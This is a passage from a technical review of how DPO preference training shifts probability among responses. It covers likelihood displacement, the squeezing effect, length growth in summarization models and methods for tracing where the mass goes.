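Later work has confirmed that chosen responses lose probability, but provides less evidence about which responses gain it. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on held-out pairs too. They also found that, in the model before DPO, the gradients of the two log-probabilities pointed in similar directions (had a positive inner product) for 71.4% of the held-out pairs. A positive inner product is necessary but not sufficient for a pair's own update to lower the probability of its chosen response, so the share of pairs that do this is at most 71.4% and probably well below it.

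Yang and colleagues blame pairs whose two responses are nearly the same, and give two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the responses share a sentence about Dan getting a coke, and the chosen response adds that Dan is the protagonist. In the other, both responses are the single word "Female." If those two strings are identical, their gradients cancel exactly and the pair has no effect on training, so the harm must come from pairs that are similar but not identical. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model comes to favour responses that are neither chosen nor rejected, but they don't identify which.

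*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues against filtering out similar pairs because they may still hold useful information about which response is better. Its method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The experiments include the newer Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. The changes in likelihood for individual pairs are consistent with less displacement, but for the move from refusal to compliance, the paper relies on the 2024 result.

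*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model with about a billion parameters that complied with harmful requests from the start. Three rounds of DPO failed to teach it to refuse. In one round, which used pairs the model had generated itself, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model still refused none of 16 held-out requests. Unlike Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this model had little probability of refusal for DPO to displace. But both models learned to rank the two answers correctly without becoming more likely to refuse.

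*MCP Safety Training* (2025) also started from models that seldom refused. It tested them on attacks that misuse software tools, and by its strictest measure, none refused more than 25% of the attacks before training. To improve refusals further after DPO on 4,410 pairs, the researchers turned to a method that works while the model is in use. Results like this do not contradict the SORRY-Bench experiment, because its models already refused most requests and most of its pairs contained two refusals.

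Some newer training setups avoid this problem. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a form of DPO that includes an SFT term, which largely suppressed the fall in the probability of chosen responses. The paper did not test whether the fall would have occurred without that term.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved models' general ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement in that setting is often benign rather than catastrophic. They chose refusals because responses are easy to sort into good and bad, and they left where mass goes in other settings to future work. A year later, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) said that the field still lacked a comprehensive analysis of how probabilities evolve under DPO in general settings.

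## When the model's most probable response gains

Razin and colleagues explain the rise of "Yes" by its unembedding, which can point in the same direction as the move from "Never" to "No". In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose that the displaced mass goes instead to whatever output is already most probable under the model. They call this concentration the squeezing effect, and Ren develops the idea further in the 2025 thesis.

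### One push against an unlikely output

Take a single context in which the model picks its next token, and suppose that training can change only the last layer. A gradient step that makes one token less probable changes every logit, not just that token's. If $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$ and $p^-$ that of the token being pushed down, a step of size $s$ gives

$$\Delta z^- = -s\,(1-p^-),\qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i$$

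The size $s$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden state. A token becomes less probable if its own logit falls or if the softmax's denominator grows, so the gradient step also raises the other logits. It raises the largest of them most, because the denominator is most sensitive to that one.

The table shows two steps of size 1 from the same starting point, one against the least likely of four outputs and the other against the most likely.

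| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

In the second row, A gains 0.103, but D starts at only 0.01 and loses 0.008. More than 90% of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. If training had lowered only D's logit, A, B and C would each have grown by about 0.8%. In the step against A, by contrast, B and C both gain.

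For small steps, an output other than the one under pressure gains only if

$$p_i + p^- > \sum_j p_j^2$$

With these starting probabilities, the sum is 0.54. Only outputs with a probability above 0.53 gain from a step against D, so only A gains. A step against A adds 0.70 to the left side, so all the other outputs gain. If all four outputs started at 0.25, the sum would be 0.25, and a step against any one would raise the other three equally. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most probable output other than the one the step is against always gains. They describe two other findings as trends: the effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the step is against a less probable output.

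Both conditions are common in DPO. Language models put most of their probability on a few next tokens, and preference datasets often contain responses written by people or other models, to which the model being trained gives low probability from the start. DPO then makes the rejected response even less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on each update shrinks slowly, and about 40% of its initial value is left after the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has grown by 14. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also take images, and also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which this weight often does not shrink enough.

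### Where the chosen response cancels the effect

So far the calculation has left out the chosen response. Its upward pull has the same form with the signs reversed. Write $p$ for the vector of current probabilities, and $e_+$ and $e_-$ for vectors with a 1 at the chosen or rejected token and 0 elsewhere. If both tokens follow exactly the same text, the total change in the logits is

$$s\,(e_+-p)+s\,(p-e_-)=s\,(e_+-e_-)$$

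The two terms in $p$ cancel, so only the chosen and rejected logits move, as in the model with independent logits, and the update does not favour the most probable output. Ren and Sutherland accept this point and credit it to Razin and colleagues, but argue that squeezing dominates once the two texts differ.

Ren illustrates this with a chosen response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The words "think" and "don't" both follow "I", so the terms in $p$ cancel there. But "believe" follows "I don't", which never occurs in the chosen response, so nothing offsets the push against it. If the model's most probable word after "I don't" is "know", then "know" gains probability.

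If every context had its own logits, the push would change only answers that begin with "I don't". Because contexts share weights, it also affects other answers. When only the last layer changes, the push adds the same vector of logit changes in every other context, scaled by the inner product of the two contexts' hidden states. The tokens that rise elsewhere are therefore the ones that were probable after the rejected text, whether or not they were probable in the other context. Common words and punctuation are probable in many contexts, which fits Ren's remark that squeezing drives probability towards high-frequency tokens.

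Training on the chosen response counteracts this squeezing. After "I think", it lowers the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable of them falls most. The net effect depends on how similar the contexts are and how peaked the model's distribution is in each. Ren argues that squeezing still prevails, because upward updates spread probability over many acceptable continuations, while downward updates keep reinforcing the same highly probable ones.

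The thesis tests this in a small model with 16 tokens, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The model's predictions became flatter when training only raised the probability of some sequences, and more peaked when training also lowered the probability of others with equal strength. This is weaker support than it looks because all the training sequences were uniformly random, so imitating them should flatten the predictions under any theory. When training uses both kinds of sequence, the increases and decreases in each context cancel on average, and accidental differences between the sequences could make the predictions more peaked without any squeezing.

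### Following families of responses

The better evidence comes from language models. Ren and Sutherland's 2024 paper, the source of the measurements of response types during SFT, also covers DPO. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, or UltraFeedback. After every 25 updates, they computed the average log-probability of each response type.

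The types included two kinds of ChatGPT paraphrase, one that kept the meaning but changed the form and one that kept the form but changed the meaning. They also included good answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the chosen response with its words shuffled. The last row of the table, "argmax", is a different kind of quantity. To calculate it, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model then ranked first at each position in the chosen response.

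| Type of response | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | rises | rises briefly, then falls |
| Paraphrases of the chosen one | rise slightly, then fall | fall faster than the chosen one |
| Rejected | rises slightly, then falls | falls faster than its paraphrases |
| Chosen answers to other training prompts | rise, but more slowly than the chosen one | fall |
| Shuffled words | fall | fall faster |
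| Top token at each position | rises | rises faster |

Similarity explains part of the DPO column. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, although neither appeared in training, so the effects of raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one partly spread to related text. But almost everything that Ren and Sutherland tracked lost probability, and similarity to the rejected response can hardly explain why this included shuffled words and unrelated sentences.

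The top token at each position was the exception. In the highlighted DPO run, the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses, which it trains on directly, from about −130 to −90.

This sum measures how peaked the model's predictions are along the chosen response, not the probability of a response the model would write. Each top token is predicted from the chosen response's preceding text, not from the earlier top tokens, so together they may not form a grammatical string. The top token at a given position can also change during training. If the chosen response had 100 tokens, the rise in the sum would take the typical probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53. This rise helps the chosen response where it already uses the top token, so the response's overall fall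 in probability must come from the positions where it uses a different one.

Ren repeated the measurement along randomly generated text and found the same steady rise, so the concentration is not confined to the wording of the chosen responses. Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO after zero, one and ten passes of SFT with the same learning rate, and the log-probabilities fell faster after longer SFT. They attribute this to SFT making the model more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. The direction matches their analysis, although more SFT also changes much else about a model.

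Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, independently found the same pattern. They trained a three-class classifier to favour class 0, then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. Class 2, which was not targeted, also lost probability, and only class 0 gained. They also tracked the probabilities of the chosen, rejected and most probable responses while training GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B on preference data. A modified optimizer, which their theory predicts will weaken squeezing, stopped the most probable responses from gaining probability and made the chosen ones more probable.

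The terms "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" are worth keeping apart, although Luo and colleagues treat them as synonyms. The model's most probable response can gain probability while the chosen response also gains, and the chosen response can lose probability to a response that was never among the most probable.

### Repetitive text, and a test of the cause

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing contributes to repetitive output. A language model that follows its most probable tokens too closely tends to repeat itself, and squeezing makes those tokens even more probable. Their example is an answer in which a trained model thanks the user over and over. This repetition would come from tendencies the model had before DPO, which training against rejected responses strengthens, rather than from ignoring word order, as in the bag-of-words model.

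They tested the cause by changing the training before DPO. Ordinary SFT trained Qwen1.5-1.8B only on the chosen responses. The modified version also trained it on the rejected responses, so that DPO would push down responses that were already probable, as in the step against A. In the modified run, the sum for the top tokens dropped when DPO began and stayed lower than in the ordinary run, and the other responses lost probability more slowly.

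The change also seemed to improve the answers. Before DPO, the model with the modified SFT was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons on 1,000 test prompts. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate responses from these comparisons, so the win rates do not measure repetition. They report that both models still produced repetitive answers, the modified one less often, but they give no count.

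### A theorem that sends the mass to the top output

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a more general result in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. According to the first part of their Theorem 2, if one DPO step lowers the probability of the chosen response, the rejected response does not gain probability, and the lost mass goes mainly to $y^*$, the model's most probable output. According to the second part, if only the rejected response's probability falls, the mass goes to the chosen response or to $y^*$.

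The proof of the first part starts from the fact that the other responses must together gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose. Jian and colleagues then assume that every response except these two and $y^*$ has almost no probability, and that its gradient has little in common with those of the pair. The probabilities of these remaining responses then change negligibly, so $y^*$ must gain all the lost probability. This is very close to assuming the result, because the theorem is supposed to show whether $y^*$ or the remaining responses gain that probability.

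The assumption can be reasonable for one-word answers, where three candidates may hold nearly all the probability. It fails for long answers, because the other responses may each be very improbable but are so numerous that together they can hold almost all of it. Jian and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the chosen and rejected responses are the most probable outputs. This is rarely true of a preference dataset, and it conflicts with treating $y^*$ as the most probable response.

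The claim about the rejected response is correct, but its proof has a faulty step. Jian and colleagues rely on their Corollary 2, that the change in the chosen response's probability is never below the change in the rejected one's. This holds for log-probabilities but not for probabilities. The inequality behind it reverses when the two gradients point in similar directions, which they must do for both probabilities to fall. In the earlier example, with $\|g^+\|^2=1$, $\|g^-\|^2=4$ and an inner product of 1.5, if the chosen and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the chosen one loses $0.25C$ and the rejected one only $0.0025C$. The rejected response's probability must still fall whenever the chosen one's does, because the chosen one's can fall only if $\|g^-\|$ exceeds $\|g^+\|$, which makes the inner product smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$.

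To illustrate the theorem, Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used the five most probable correct responses as the chosen set and five incorrect responses as the rejected set, leaving the model's most probable output, $y^*$, out of both. After they trained the model with DPO, the average log-probability had risen for the chosen set and fallen for the rejected set, and $y^*$ had gained probability.

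Because the chosen answers gained probability, the experiment cannot test the part of the theorem about where mass goes when chosen and rejected responses fall together. The result fits the second part, in which the chosen response and $y^*$ can share the mass that the rejected response loses, but the support is limited. The researchers used one prompt and plotted no other response outside the two sets, so their curves cannot show whether $y^*$ took most of the mass or only some. $y^*$ may also have gained because it shared wording with the correct answers. In another run with the same model, the chosen responses began to fall after an initial rise, but Jian and colleagues tracked only the chosen and rejected responses in that run.

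### Measurements on Pythia-410M

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a run in which training Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic-HH raised the measure for the most probable tokens by 5.85. Log-probabilities fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and 26.35 for rejected ones. They fell by 27.55 for unrelated responses, slightly more than for the rejected responses that DPO was pushing down.

The fall in unrelated responses is the most informative of these results. If the push spread only to text resembling the rejected response, unrelated text should have fallen much less than the rejected response. Squeezing predicts a fall in almost everything except the most probable response. As with all long responses, these log-probabilities are a poor measure of how much mass moved, and the most probable response's rise is far smaller than the 50 in Ren and Sutherland's run.

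The paper's remedy is also a test of the cause. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a gate, a factor that stays near one while the response's tokens are fairly probable and approaches zero when they no longer are. IPO, the loss that stops widening the gap at a fixed target, is a useful comparison because it happened to reach the same gap.

| Change in log-probability | DPO | IPO | DPO with the gate |
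|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 | −0.95 | +1.17 |
| Rejected | −26.35 | −9.43 | −7.31 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 | −7.82 | −1.42 |
| Gap between chosen and rejected | +14.45 | +8.48 | +8.48 |

The gated run reached the same gap as IPO but took far less probability from unrelated responses. This supports the idea that pushing down responses that are already improbable causes most of the damage. The test doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the gate also weakens the downward push relative to the upward pull, which alone would help the chosen responses.

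Ren and Sutherland's modified SFT makes rejected responses more probable before DPO. At least in this small model, it reduced the general fall but did little for the chosen responses. Unrelated responses lost 20.27 instead of 27.55, while the chosen responses lost 12.20, about as much as without the modification.

The effect varied widely between models. On the same dataset, chosen responses lost 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. But rejected responses in LLaMA-7B fell by only 0.88, so training had barely separated the pairs and had done little of the pushing down that leads to squeezing. The small loss therefore does not show that LLaMA-7B resists squeezing.

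### Where the two accounts disagree

The effect of one small step on a third response $y$ has two factors. With $g_y$ for the gradient of its log-probability and $C$ as before,

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx C\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\langle g_y,\;g^+-g^-\rangle$$

A response gains a lot of mass if it is already probable and its gradient has a large positive inner product with the update direction, which is the preferred response's gradient minus the dispreferred response's. The squeezing account focuses on responses with large $\pi(y\mid x)$ and explains why their inner products should also be large. The embedding account considers only the inner product, which depends on how the model represents the words. The two accounts give the same prediction when the gradient of the model's most probable response also points in the update direction.

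They differ most clearly for one-token answers to the same prompt, where the squeezing terms cancel and only the movement of the hidden state remains. The results for OLMo-1B fit this. After SFT, the most likely answer outside the preference pair was probably "Maybe" or "Perhaps", but "Yes" was among the largest early gainers in every run.

With longer answers, both mechanisms can operate at once. Suppose someone asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and the preferred answer is "No, it isn't" while the rejected one is "It is never safe". At the first word the two answers still share a context, so the embedding account applies. After "It is", only the rejected answer supplies an update, and lowering the probability of "never" raises that of whichever word the model already favoured there. The displacement is benign if that word was "not" and catastrophic if it was "safe". Whether squeezing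 is harmful therefore depends on the model's existing preferences, whereas under the embedding account a harmful answer can gain probability even if the model had seldom given it.

Researchers could separate the two by choosing prompts where the most probable token and the token with the best-aligned unembedding are different. They would then train on one set of pairs whose answers differ at the first word, and on a second set in which the same two words follow different openings. If squeezing matters, the gain should shift towards the most probable token when training on the second set. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

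The refusal experiment rules out the simplest version of the squeezing account, in which mass flows to whatever kind of answer the model usually gives. Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually refused dangerous requests before DPO, yet the mass moved from refusals to compliant answers. This result does not contradict the squeezing mechanism itself, because squeezing acts on tokens rather than kinds of answer, and it cancels wherever two refusals share an opening.

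## Summarization models: longer answers, and gains that can help

In the refusal experiment, a judge could sort answers into refusals and compliant answers. Summaries don't fall into two clear groups, but researchers can measure their length and ask a judge which of two is better. Several studies from 2024 did both with TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of short summaries that people had compared. The trained models' summaries give some idea of where the displaced mass went.

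### An average that has to fall

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, used it to explain why likelihoods fall during DPO. Averaging the log-ratio over the reference model's own outputs gives

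$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Both sides are zero when DPO starts, and any change in the model's distribution makes them negative. Responses sampled from the reference model therefore lose log-probability on average, whether training makes the model better or worse.

We can't tell from the identity which responses gain probability. Suppose a post has only three possible summaries. A and B are good, and C rambles.

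| | A | B | C | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One trained model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.105 |
| Another trained model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.105 |

The average is the same whether the probability that A lost went to B or to C.

For chosen responses, the result depends on what happened before DPO. If $p$ is the distribution that the chosen responses come from, their average log-ratio is

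$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. If SFT matched $p$ perfectly, the first term would be zero and the chosen responses could only lose log-probability on average. If SFT left a gap or was skipped, DPO could bring the model closer to $p$ and raise their average log-probability. This fits what Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw when they trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen summaries' rewards stayed above zero.

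They conclude that DPO after such SFT makes all the training data less likely "in favor of extrapolated responses", and they warn of overfitting. Their conclusion is stronger than the identity, which is about an average and allows individual chosen responses to become more likely.

Averaging the log-ratio over the trained model's outputs instead reverses the sign, because the average is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is nonnegative. These outputs have gained log-probability on average, so they are a natural place to look for the displaced mass.

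### Answers twice as long

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on TL;DR and on Anthropic-HH and sampled 256 answers from each model. The chosen responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 against 35.2 tokens in TL;DR and 79.6 against 75.7 in Anthropic-HH. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than is usual in the training data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

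In a crude model, a small change in log-probability can double the length of summaries. Suppose that at each token a model has a 1 in 36 chance of ending its summary, which makes the average length 36 tokens. If training halves that chance, the average length doubles, and the share of summaries longer than 72 tokens rises from 13% to 37%. Yet a 36-token summary loses only 0.2 in log-probability, because the tokens before the end become slightly more likely. The change also widens the log-probability gap between a 38-token chosen summary and a 35-token rejected one by 0.04. This gain is tiny for one pair, but it is positive for every pair in which the chosen summary is longer.

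Park and colleagues also found a weak link or none between implicit reward and length on the responses in the dataset. On the models' own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in implicit reward, depending on the strength of a length penalty used in training. Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, longer answers had tended to gain more log-probability.

Part of this correlation would appear even if training did not push the model towards longer answers. At each step, the expected log-ratio of the token the model picks is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and a longer answer sums more of these terms. The lengths of the sampled answers are therefore stronger evidence of such a push than the correlation is.

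The length penalty (R-DPO) adds $\alpha(|y^+|-|y^-|)$ to the expression inside $\sigma$, so a smaller gap in implicit reward is enough when the chosen response is the longer one. It brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. On TL;DR, it slightly reduced how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

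Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models with $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were close to 15% higher on TL;DR and 20% higher on Anthropic-HH. The penalized models had also moved further from the reference model. Some of the probability they shifted must have gone to answers that GPT-4 preferred for reasons other than length.

### What a wider search finds

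Sampling shows what a model usually writes. Beam search looks for its most probable responses by extending several partial responses at once and keeping the most probable few after each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues ran beam search on DPO models trained with three values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the results with the preferred summaries for 256 held-out posts.

Searching with five beams instead of one raised win rates by 10 to 15%. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. So the most probable summaries from a wide search were worse than those from a narrower one.

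The formula for the best policy explains why this resembles exploiting a faulty reward model. For a given prompt, $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ equals the implicit reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so searching for probable responses also searches for responses with a high implicit reward. If that reward is too high for long summaries, a wider search is more likely to find them. But the experiment doesn't show how much probability DPO moved to those summaries. Measuring that would require running the same search on the reference model, since wide searches can also find poor text in models not trained with DPO.

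### Win rates rise, then fall

DPO can make summaries longer and worse, but it can also improve a model while the chosen responses lose probability. The best evidence comes from the 2024 overoptimization study that also contains the tree experiment. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 TL;DR pairs. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and saved checkpoints during training. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

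Win rates first rose and then declined as the average log-probability of chosen summaries in held-out data fell. With small values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best within the first quarter of the training pass. Win rates declined soonest for the 1-billion-parameter model and hardly declined at all for the largest model trained with IPO.

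The win rate tells us something about destinations. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that the judge prefers summary $y$ to the dataset's summary. The win rate for a post is then

$$W=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,w(y)$$

When $W$ rises, probability has moved, on balance, from summaries less likely to win to summaries more likely to win. Early in training, the displaced mass therefore went mostly to better summaries, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but later it went mostly to worse ones.

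This total doesn't show which summaries gained probability. The same rise could come from many slightly better summaries or a few much better ones, and some bad summaries may have gained too. The total also doesn't show whether the gains came from the chosen summaries, each of which had too little probability to affect $W$ noticeably. GPT-4's preference for long answers may also account for some of the early rise.

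Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods are "even necessary for improvement". For a reference model that matches the chosen summaries, this follows from the KL identity, because any change to the model lowers their average log-probability. This doesn't mean that the fall causes the improvement, or that a larger fall would help more. In an appendix, they suggest more cautiously that a small amount of extrapolation may be necessary and too much may do harm.

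Length alone doesn't explain the later decline. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still got worse when its training included the R-DPO length penalty, so some of the mass probably went to summaries that were worse in other ways. Length also explained much less of the variance in log-ratios for the two larger models than for the 1-billion-parameter model.

Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. A developer tracking these usual training metrics would not see when further training began to harm the model.

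In a 2026 experiment, the decline followed little initial gain. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with $\beta=0.01$ and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those from the model before this training. The table also gives the win rates for SquaredPO, a modified loss that in effect increases $\beta$ for a response as the response loses probability.

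| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass of DPO, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO limited the fall and also avoided the later damage, but the trained model wasn't clearly better than the one before training. The model had no SFT on the chosen summaries before DPO, so the argument from SFT cannot explain why they lost probability.

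Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that chosen responses also lose probability on held-out pairs, and they warn that this can harm generalization. It does not always do so. In the Pythia runs, win rates on new posts were still rising while held-out chosen summaries lost probability. The Llama results show, however, that training repeatedly on the same pairs can do harm.

### Length and style in later work

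Newer models still write longer answers after DPO. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of general prompts labelled by 227 people. The average answer grew from 289 tokens after SFT to 385 after DPO in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and from 310 to 378 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

MultiPref's annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured longer answers, but the models' use of Markdown hardly changed. After adjusting for answer length, the share of Qwen's answers with Markdown went from 58% to 62%, a difference within the variation between runs, and Llama's share stayed at about 56%. Both models had still learned something about the preference, because their implicit rewards predicted the labels better when only one of the two responses used Markdown. A preference that a model has learned for ranking pairs may therefore have little effect on what it writes.

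In another test, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated annotators with a bias towards certain first names. They then measured the probability the model gave each group of names at the position of the signature. In Qwen, DPO raised the probability of a name associated with women from 0.50 to 0.96, and that of a name associated with Black people from 0.52 to 0.99. As with the bold headings, DPO turned a moderate difference in the data into a near-certainty in the output, since names associated with Black people had won only about two thirds of the comparisons in which only the name differed.

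Such features can also crowd out the lesson that a dataset should teach. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the chosen response with accuracy

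$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

For a feature with shares of 0.9 and 0.3, that is 80%. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. Models trained on data from a single pair of writers ranked the responses correctly about 27% more often than models trained on data from many writers, but improved less on benchmarks. OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score rose 4.8 points with the original data and fell 0.1 with the single-pair data. Curci and colleagues think the models learned to recognize the writer's style. They did not measure which outputs gained probability, so the evidence for a shift towards that style is indirect.

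Penalizing length doesn't always prevent long answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that two length corrections, one of them R-DPO, shortened answers only slightly when the researchers repeated DPO on newly generated responses.

A stronger penalty can also move probability towards another unwanted feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, saw this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. A length penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar effect with DPO. R-DPO at its published strength cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before training, and raised the share containing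 Markdown to 70%, higher than after ordinary DPO.

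## How to trace the shift when responses cannot be listed

Win rates and answer lengths give some evidence of where the probability mass went in the summarization models, but each reduces a whole distribution to one number. A fuller trace would show how much probability moved, which responses gained it and which lost it. For answers longer than a few tokens, every tracing method captures only part of the shift.

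### Subtracting the pair

The cheapest method needs nothing but the training pairs, since any probability that a pair loses must go to other responses. Cho and colleagues tracked

$$\log\left(\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right)$$

during their 2025 run with a small Qwen model, which used roughly 640 pairs. The learning rate was 50 to 100 times those in their main experiments. The decline under DPO was gradual. The quantity stayed stable under their own loss, which stops rewarding further falls in the rejected response once its probability is far below the reference model's.

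A fall in the log of a pair's total probability shows that mass has left the pair, but not whether it went to paraphrases of the chosen response or to gibberish. The log scale also makes it hard to see how much mass moved. The log of a sum of two probabilities is at most 0.69 above the larger of the two logs, so for long responses the curve is nearly the same as that of the more probable response. Averaging the logs over pairs can even show a fall when total mass has risen. If one pair's total rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's falls from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-50}$, the average log falls by 22, although the two pairs together have gained mass.

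Subtraction can also miss serious damage. When Cho and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO, the chosen responses approached a probability of 100%, so hardly any mass can have left those pairs. Yet when asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, this model wrote a long chain of meaningless fractions. The model trained with plain DPO got stuck repeating one equation. Only the comparison with the reference model shows that DPO did not introduce the looping, because the reference model's answer also ended in a loop.

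### Sampling from both models

A response that has gained 0.1 in probability now has a probability of at least 0.1, so about one sample in ten from the trained model will contain it. That makes sampling a good way to find the gainers. For a given prompt:

1. Sample responses from the trained model at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens.
2. Compute the probability of each sampled response under the reference model ($p_{\text{before}}$) and the trained model ($p_{\text{after}}$).
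3. Average $\max(0,\,1-p_{\text{before}}/p_{\text{after}})$ over the samples.

The result estimates the total mass moved, because

$$\sum_y \max(0,\,p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}})=\sum_y p_{\text{after}}\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

and the right-hand side is an average over the trained model's own responses. Statisticians call this total the total variation distance.

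Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 after it. The first two lost probability, so they count as zero when sampled. The third counts as $1-0.2/0.6=2/3$ and is sampled 60% of the time, so the average is 0.4, which equals the probability the third response gained.

Samples from the old model show which responses lost probability. With the two probabilities swapped, the formula gives the first response a weight of $1-0.3/0.5=0.4$. That response makes up half the samples, so it contributes 0.2. The second has a weight of $2/3$ and makes up 30% of the samples, so it also contributes 0.2. The total is again 0.4, because the probability lost must equal the probability gained.

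Each sample contributes a value between 0 and 1, so the standard error with 500 samples is at most 0.022. The sampling settings matter more than this error. Many studies use a lower temperature or drop the least likely tokens, which changes the distribution they sample from. The probabilities in step 2 must then include the same changes, or the estimate will be wrong.

### Why long answers need grouping

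For long answers, this estimate can be accurate but useless. Suppose an answer has 500 places where either of two synonyms would do, and training raises the model's probability of picking the first from 0.5 to 0.6 at each place. No reader would notice, but these small differences multiply across the whole string. An answer from the trained model contains about 300 of the favoured synonyms, compared with about 250 before. About 98% of the probability mass has moved between exact strings, although the content of the answers is the same.

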